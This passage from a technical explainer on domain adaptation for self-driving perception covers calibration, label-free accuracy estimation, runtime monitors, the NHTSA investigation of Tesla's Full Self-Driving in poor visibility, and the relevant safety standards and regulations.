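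Prolonged entropy minimisation can make confidence almost useless for finding errors. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) ran Tent for 50 rounds on small damaged images. Afterwards, a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The change in confidence from before to after adaptation distinguished the two 89 per cent of the time, which gives a team that adapts a network good reason to keep the original for comparison.

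### Familiar features for unfamiliar inputs

DANN's loss contains no entropy term, but alignment can raise confidence in another way. The last layers compute the confidence from the features alone. If the target features have exactly the same distribution as the source features, so do the confidences. Suppose the network is calibrated on the source and is right 95 per cent of the time there. Its average confidence is then 95 per cent in both domains. If its target accuracy is 70 per cent, its target ECE is at least 25, because the ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. For any perfectly aligned network that is calibrated on the source,

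ECE_target ≥ accuracy_source − accuracy_target

The network's confidence does not reflect the drop in accuracy. Before adaptation it might have done so in part, because networks trained on game images tend to be unsure over large areas of real photographs. Alignment removes this warning whether or not it matches the right classes. When it does match them, accuracy also rises and the confidence is justified.

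Perfect alignment is a limiting case, and the inequality doesn't show how close real networks come to it. Wang, Long and colleagues found the same rise in ECE with DAN and JAN, which minimise forms of maximum mean discrepancy and have no entropy term. This fits the explanation, but their experiments don't separate the movement of features from other effects of training, so the mechanism remains an inference.

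### Less domain information for monitors

Some monitors compare a network's features with those from training and raise an alarm if they differ. Adversarial training removes exactly such differences. The definition of the H-divergence limits what a monitor can then achieve, provided the monitor is one of the classifiers in H:

alarm rate on target − alarm rate on source ≤ ½·d_H

When the divergence is 1.8, a monitor that raises false alarms on 5 per cent of clear images could detect up to 95 per cent of foggy ones. If alignment reduces the divergence to 0.2, a monitor with the same false-alarm rate can detect at most 15 per cent.

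This too is an inference from the definition, not a result from tests of driving monitors. It applies to single images, but over several hundred independent images, an alarm rate of 15 per cent is easy to distinguish from 5 per cent. A monitor that uses the camera image itself, or features from a separate unadapted network, would keep the information that alignment removes. Flagging every foggy image would help little if the adapted network handled fog well, so a monitor needs to track errors as well as unfamiliar conditions.

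### Estimating accuracy from a confidence threshold

Individual confidences may be wrong and still help to estimate accuracy over a whole set of images. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works as follows:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on labelled source images that it did not train on, for example 90 per cent.
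2. Find the confidence that 10 per cent of these images fall below, for example 0.7.
3. Count the target images below the same threshold. If 35 per cent of foggy images fall below 0.7, the estimated accuracy in fog is 65 per cent.

The threshold can also apply to entropy. In tests on image and text classifiers, the estimated accuracy usually differed from the true accuracy by an average of 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. The average error rose to between 6.6 and 18.3 points when the target contained new kinds of objects within the known classes, as would happen if a network learned "vehicle" from cars and vans and was then tested on tractors. ATC still did better than the other methods in these tests.

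Garg and colleagues mostly tested ATC on networks trained only on source data. Adaptation can break ATC, because any loss that raises confidence on target images also moves some of them above the threshold. Under perfect alignment, the same share of images falls below the threshold in both domains, so ATC returns the source accuracy.

### Agreement between networks

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use several networks. Two networks agree on an image if they predict the same class, which anyone can check without labels. Across many pairs of networks, agreement on the target often rises in a straight line with agreement on the source, after a transformation Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy then follows nearly the same line:

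Φ⁻¹(accuracy_target) = a·Φ⁻¹(accuracy_source) + b

The method fits a and b to the agreements and applies them to each network's source accuracy. For small images with artificial fog, the fit gave a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A network with 95 per cent source accuracy would have an estimated accuracy of 88.3 per cent in fog. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4 per cent.

A refined version, which also uses each network's own agreements, had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points on the eight datasets where the relationship was linear. On two others, tissue images from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different cameras, the relationship was not linear and the error was about 5 points. One advantage of the method is that a poor fit is visible without labels. It needs at least three networks, but these can be versions saved during one training run, with somewhat larger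 errors.

Comparing the predictions of two adapted networks can reveal some wrong alignments that their confidence does not. In the one-dimensional counterexample, one network might learn the correct match and the other the reversed one. They would then agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, so at least one must be wrong. But if both learned the reversed match, they would agree on every input, and the comparison would miss the error. Networks that adapt by the same method, or train on the same pseudo-labels, may well make the same mistakes.

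### Estimates for detectors

A detector's accuracy also depends on where it places its boxes, so estimators for detection use the boxes themselves. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, look at the many overlapping candidate boxes that a detector produces before it discards duplicates. They compute two scores:

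- **Consistency** is high when an unsure final box closely matches the area covered by its candidates. This suggests that the detector keeps returning to a place with no object.
- **Reliability** is high when most candidates around a confident box are also confident, which suggests a correct detection.

A linear formula converts the two scores into an estimate of average precision. Yoo and colleagues fitted it on labelled datasets with ten kinds of image damage at five levels, or with ordinary augmentation, and tested it on a dataset left out of the fitting. The datasets included Cityscapes and KITTI.

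The typical error (root mean square) was 4.6 points for cars and 3.6 for pedestrians, compared with 9.2 and 6.6 for ATC adapted to boxes. The method's errors are still large, given that the average precisions were mostly below 40. For AP50, the error in one test on cars was 10.2 points, more than many of the gains that adaptation papers report. Errors also grew as the damage became more severe. The method needs a varied collection of labelled datasets. A missed pedestrian with no candidate box also contributes to neither score.

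*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) needs no fitted formula. It alters each image in several ways and measures how well the detector's boxes overlap across the versions. The score matched standard label-based measures more than 90 per cent of the time on KITTI and a general image collection. It is a proxy for reliability and does not give an accuracy figure, so a detector that misses the same person in every version of an image can still score well.

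*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that methods based on average confidence usually overestimate a detector's performance under shift, and do so more when the mix of predicted classes changes. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) points out that visually similar shifts can affect detectors differently, so a team cannot judge the risk by looking at the images.

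A segmentation network's average confidence estimates its pixel accuracy, with an error no larger than the expected calibration error (ECE) on the same pixels. But the target-domain ECE is hard to determine without target labels.

### What no label-free test can detect

A test that uses no target labels must give the same result for two target domains with the same inputs but different correct labels, even if the network is right in one and wrong in the other. Garg and colleagues prove that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if further assumptions, together with the source data and the target inputs, uniquely determine the target labels. Without such assumptions, estimating the accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

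Less extreme cases have the same ambiguity. Suppose half of the source frames contain a pedestrian. The network reports a pedestrian in 80 per cent of those frames and in 10 per cent of the others, so its error rate is 15 per cent. On the target, it reports pedestrians in 17 per cent of frames. Two explanations fit:

- **Label shift.** Only 10 per cent of target frames contain pedestrians, and the network recognises them as well as before. Its error rate is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 11 per cent.
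- **Covariate shift.** The mix of frames has changed, but each kind of report is as trustworthy as before. On the source, 11.1 per cent of positive reports and 18.2 per cent of negative reports were wrong. The error rate is therefore 0.17 × 0.111 + 0.83 × 0.182 = 17 per cent.

The network's outputs are the same in both cases, so choosing between the explanations requires an assumption. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimators commonly assume covariate shift, an assumption that can fail in snow.

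### A small labelled sample

Labels for a random sample of target items settle the question without any assumption about the type of shift. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin E at 95 per cent confidence, a team needs about

n = 1.96²·p·(1 − p) / E²

labelled items. For an error rate of about 10 per cent and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² = 384.2, so 385 items are enough. That would usually distinguish the 11 per cent in the pedestrian example from the 17. The number doesn't depend on how many images the fleet has recorded, but it grows quickly with precision. A margin of 1 point would take about 3,460 items.

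The formula assumes that the 385 items are independent. Consecutive frames from one drive show nearly the same thing, as do neighbouring pixels, so 385 of either contain much less information than 385 independent items. Fully labelling 385 bad-weather images at 3.3 hours each would take about 1,270 hours, but to estimate pixel accuracy, annotators could label one random pixel in each of 385 images from different places and drives.

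Checking 385 of a detector's boxes gives the share that are false alarms, but not the share of objects it misses. To estimate the share of pedestrians it misses, annotators must first find about 385 pedestrians without relying on the detector's output. In dense fog, they may need a clear view of the same scene, as ACDC's annotators did. A separate estimate for children or cyclists needs its own sample of similar size.

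The same labels can help correct the network's confidence, since temperature scaling fits only one number. Labels used for fitting or for choosing settings no longer give an unbiased check, so a team should set some aside. Measuring rare failures takes far more data. If the network makes no errors on 385 items, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A sample from autumn fog is a poor guide to accuracy in January snow, and Garg and colleagues warn that collecting labels becomes especially expensive when the target keeps changing.

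## Detecting degraded perception on the road

A labelled test measures perception only on the roads and in the weather it sampled, and a car may later encounter conditions the test didn't cover, such as a fog bank. An onboard system therefore has to detect that perception has degraded early enough for the vehicle or its driver to respond.

A car travelling at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop once the brakes are on. Software that reacts in half a second needs 50 metres in total, while a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to look up, understand an alert and brake needs 90. If fog has cut the perception network's range to 60 metres, the software can still stop for a stationary car, but a driver alerted when that car comes into range will hit it. A supervised system therefore has to alert the driver when the range shrinks, before an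 obstacle comes into view.

A runtime monitor is software that checks perception during driving and can trigger an alert, a lower speed or a stop. Its detection rate is the share of degraded situations in which it raises an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of normal situations in which it does. Because most driving is normal, false alarms can outnumber true ones even when the false-alarm rate is low. If visibility is badly reduced in 2 per cent of driving minutes, and a monitor raises an alarm in 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest, it gives 18 true alarms and 49 false ones in 1,000 minutes. Drivers soon ignore such a monitor, so its developers have a reason to raise the alarm threshold, which also delays or removes true alarms.

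### Checks on the image

The simplest monitors check the camera image for low contrast, blur, glare or dirt on the lens. They do not use the perception network's features, so feature alignment cannot weaken them.

*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) describes a health score for cameras and tests it on twelve kinds of degradation. The score falls smoothly as fog, rain or snow gets heavier, and drops sharply when something covers part of the lens. Its correlation with an object detector's accuracy was 0.95 in fog and 0.99 in rain, but only 0.25 for a covered lens, probably because dirt that hides the road does much more harm than dirt that hides the sky. The high correlations are also less impressive than they look, since any score that falls steadily as fog thickens will track a detector whose accuracy falls steadily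 too.

The score usually crossed its warning threshold before the detector reached a predefined failure point. The margin was wide in fog and snow and narrowest in motion blur. The right threshold depends on the vehicle, its intended operating conditions and the acceptable number of false warnings, so the margins are of little use until a manufacturer has specified all three.

A monitor can also detect some kinds of weather and miss others. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) tests a monitor that marks the degraded parts of a camera image. Heavy computed fog changed 95 per cent of the image on average, and the monitor marked about two thirds of the affected area. Heavy computed rain changed 58 per cent of the image, but the monitor marked none of it, because rain streaks leave the local texture intact. Missing the rain did no harm in those experiments, because rain did not change the collision rate.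 Rain might change the collision rate with another network, so a monitor needs to be tested together with the network it protects.

An image-quality check also passes any sharp image, even if the scene is unfamiliar to the network. For example, a network trained on summer images may mistake a snow-covered road for a sidewalk, even in bright sunshine with excellent visibility.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

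Out-of-distribution detectors, which usually compare an input's features with those from training, are meant for that case. A common version stores the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the training features and computes, for a new feature vector z,

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ·Σ⁻¹·(z − μ)

With a single feature, d is the distance from the average in standard deviations. Suppose the feature measures contrast, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25 in clear weather. If the values follow a normal distribution, an alarm that triggers when d exceeds 1.96 gives false alarms on 5 per cent of clear images. A foggy image with a value of 1 has d = 4 and triggers the alarm. If adversarial training has raised the value for foggy images to 1.8, d is 0.8 and the alarm does not trigger, whether or not the network now recognises the pedestrians in them.

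How unfamiliar an image looks is only loosely related to whether the perception system will make an error. A new advertisement on a passing bus can be harmless, while a road with a pedestrian hidden by fog can look like an ordinary empty road. Li, Geng and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a discriminator to identify normal LiDAR scans and skip their restoration. Skipping reduced the accuracy gain by about a quarter, so the discriminator must have passed some scans that restoration would have improved.

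Rates per image are also a poor guide to performance over a whole drive. At 30 images a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent means 108 false alarms an hour. Requiring ten flagged images in a row before raising an alarm would delay it by a third of a second, or about 7 metres at 72 km/h. This would remove nearly all false alarms if they occurred at random, but in practice they cluster, because a low sun or an unusual tunnel stays in view for many images.

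### Disagreement between sensors

If radar reports a vehicle ahead and the camera does not, one of them is wrong. This check needs no model of normal data, and it can reveal a missed object, which neither an image check nor the network's own confidence reliably does. Its value depends on whether the sensors fail separately. Suppose one sensor misses 20 per cent of vehicles in fog and another misses 10 per cent:

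| Misses | Both sensors miss | Sensors disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 26% |
| Second sensor misses only vehicles that the first also misses | 10% | 10% |

The individual miss rates are the same in both rows, but five times as many vehicles go unnoticed in the second. Cameras and LiDAR both depend on light, which fog scatters, so they probably miss the same vehicles more often than a camera and a radar do. A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views or successive images, but fog affects all of them.

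False alarms come from objects that only one sensor can detect. For example, a metal bridge above the road may return a strong radar echo. The disagreement between sensors is not enough to determine which one is right, and if the car brakes for every such echo, it will brake unnecessarily for bridges.

Adaptation can weaken this check too. A LiDAR network trained on camera pseudo-labels, as in Yang's eight-beam experiment, is more likely to be wrong where the camera is wrong, in which case the two agree despite the error.

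### Limits on driving conditions

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a manufacturer intends the system to drive, such as motorways by day with at least 150 metres of visibility. Outside these conditions, the system should not start or, if it is already driving, should hand over to the driver or stop safely. Such limits help even when nobody knows how the network would fail outside them.

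A vehicle can enforce limits on road type and time of day with a map and a clock. Weather limits are harder to enforce because the vehicle has to measure the weather with the same sensors that the weather degrades. A forecast may predict fog for the region without locating the fog bank in the next valley. The limits also have to match the network's weaknesses. A visibility limit, for example, does not exclude fresh snow under a clear sky, even if the network performs poorly in those conditions.

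The limits can be gradual, with the car slowing as its perception range shrinks. With the braking figures used above and no driver involved, a range of 50 metres allows 72 km/h and a range of 20 metres allows 43 km/h. ROADVIEW, a European research project that presented its results in August 2026, combined visibility detection with speed control that depends on the weather. According to CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow*, the partners tested their systems in a hall that can produce 120 millimetres of rain an hour and fog with a visibility of about 7 metres. Researchers can repeat a test exactly in such a hall, for instance before and after adapting a network. Removing false LiDAR returns caused by weather improved accuracy modestly, by up to 2 per cent for object detection and about 5 per cent for segmentation.

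### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The best-documented case of degraded perception in cars on public roads comes from a US investigation of Tesla. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a camera-only system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

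On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall request. By then the investigation included nine crashes, one of them fatal, and covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. Six more recent incidents were under review. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the suspected defect as a failure of FSD's "degradation detection system" to recognise that poor visibility has impaired FSD, or to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

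Tesla introduced the monitor when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, which does not mean it would have prevented them. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency is also concerned about the updated version.

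Nine crashes do not give a failure rate. Nobody outside Tesla knows how often the monitor worked and a driver took over in time, and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The agency has since asked for the missing figures. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, demands the following, among much else:

- the mileage driven with FSD each month
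- the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for the old and the new version of the visibility monitor
- the time from the first appearance of an obscured area to its recognition, and from there to an alert
- the conditions that the system cannot recognise
- the reasons for a change in 2024 that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime
- all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us"

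The letter also asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether this made the system miss more real hazards.

Tesla maintains that the driver remains responsible. Its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of the owner's manual, warns that rain, snow, direct sun or fog "can significantly degrade performance" and that the driver must be ready to take over at all times. The company also said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing the camera signal, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA contrasts warnings like the manual's with the company's advertising. Its letter quotes a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", written in reply to a user who had said that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The monitor is meant to alert drivers when perception is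 failing, which a general warning in a manual can't do.

Most of Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) postponed eight of them, including the details of each crash, to 23 September. The counts for the monitor were still due on 12 August. By early December the agency had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation.

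None of these documents says that Tesla used adversarial feature alignment or any other form of domain adaptation. The case illustrates silent degradation in deployed vehicles but is not evidence for or against the method.

### What standards and rules require

Traditional safety engineering deals with faults, such as a broken cable or a programming error, which ISO 26262 covers. A camera network that misses a pedestrian in fog may have no such fault, because every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from these functional insufficiencies, meaning an incomplete specification or performance that is too low for some situation. A condition that exposes the weakness, such as fog, is called a triggering condition. Developers have to search for triggering conditions, estimate the risk, improve the function or restrict its use, and then show that the remaining risk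 is acceptable.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Testing should reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and uncover unknown ones. Unlabelled fleet recordings can help find the unknown ones, but someone has to establish what was on the road before a recording can count as evidence that the network handled it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this thinking to machine learning. It calls for safety requirements specific to the AI system, data that the developer can show is suitable, a structured argument that the evidence supports the requirements, and monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard. Neither document prescribes a training method or a minimum accuracy, so an adapted network is acceptable, like any other, if the argument for its safety holds.

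ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The binding rules in Europe come from UN regulations and EU law, and they differ according to who is driving:

- **UN Regulation 171** covers driver assistance in which the driver stays responsible. The manufacturer has to declare the system's boundaries, and the system has to try to detect when it reaches them and inform the driver.
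- **UN Regulation 157** covers automated lane keeping, during which the driver may attend to other things. It explicitly requires a strategy for detecting and compensating for weather that shortens the sensors' range, for example by slowing down or returning control. A driver who receives such a request normally has at least 10 seconds before the car begins to stop by itself.
- **EU Regulation 2022/1426** covers vehicles that drive themselves fully. The system has to recognise the limits of its operational design domain and bring the vehicle to a safe state when it can't continue.

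The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for AI in vehicles to this body of law. The United States has no comparable approval before sale, so manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA can investigate and seek recalls afterwards, as in the Tesla case.

Regulators can approve a system in advance without making the evidence public. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports that FSD (Supervised) received approval in the Netherlands in April, but *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch file is sealed. Outsiders therefore can't check how the system performed in fog or snow.

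### Evidence for an adapted model

A manufacturer needs labelled tests for each condition in the operational design domain, and for each kind of road user, before it installs an adapted network. An average over conditions can hide a weakness such as the low scores for people in ACDC's fog images. With five conditions (clear, fog, rain, snow and night) and three groups (pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles), there are 15 combinations. Each needs 385 independent objects, the sample size derived earlier for a margin of 3 points, so the test needs 5,775 labelled objects in total. The images should show real weather and come from drives not used for training or choosing settings. Clear weather must be included because strict alignment can reduce accuracy there.

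The adapted network should be compared with a fair source-only model and with a model trained on whatever target labels the manufacturer can afford.

The network also needs testing together with its monitor, since adaptation can change both. The number that matters for silent failure is the share of images with a serious error and no alarm:

silent failures = error rate × (1 − share of errors that the monitor flags)

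Suppose adaptation halves the serious errors in fog, but also makes foggy features look so normal that the monitor flags fewer of the errors that remain:

| Network | Images with a serious error | Errors flagged | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| Adapted | 10% | 40% | 6% |

The adapted network does better on every measure used in the adaptation literature, but it fails without warning the driver 50 per cent more often. These figures are invented, but the published benchmarks could not rule out such a result because they score the network without a monitor. A monitor that works on the raw image or a separate sensor might still catch 80 per cent of failures, which would reduce silent failures to 2 per cent.

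Testing the monitor takes more data than testing the network, because the share of errors it catches can be estimated only from cases where the network fails. If a network misses 10 per cent of pedestrians in fog, 385 labelled pedestrians contain about 39 misses. If the monitor flags 80 per cent of those misses, that estimate has a margin of error of about 13 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes 246 misses, or about 2,460 labelled pedestrians in fog alone. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a separate test on long stretches of ordinary driving. Measuring the delay before an alarm requires recordings of vehicles entering fog, which single-image datasets like ACDC cannot supply.

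This evidence applies only to one version of the network and one set of sensors. If the manufacturer adapts the network again for the next winter or replaces the camera, the old thresholds may no longer fit, and both the network and the monitor need retesting.
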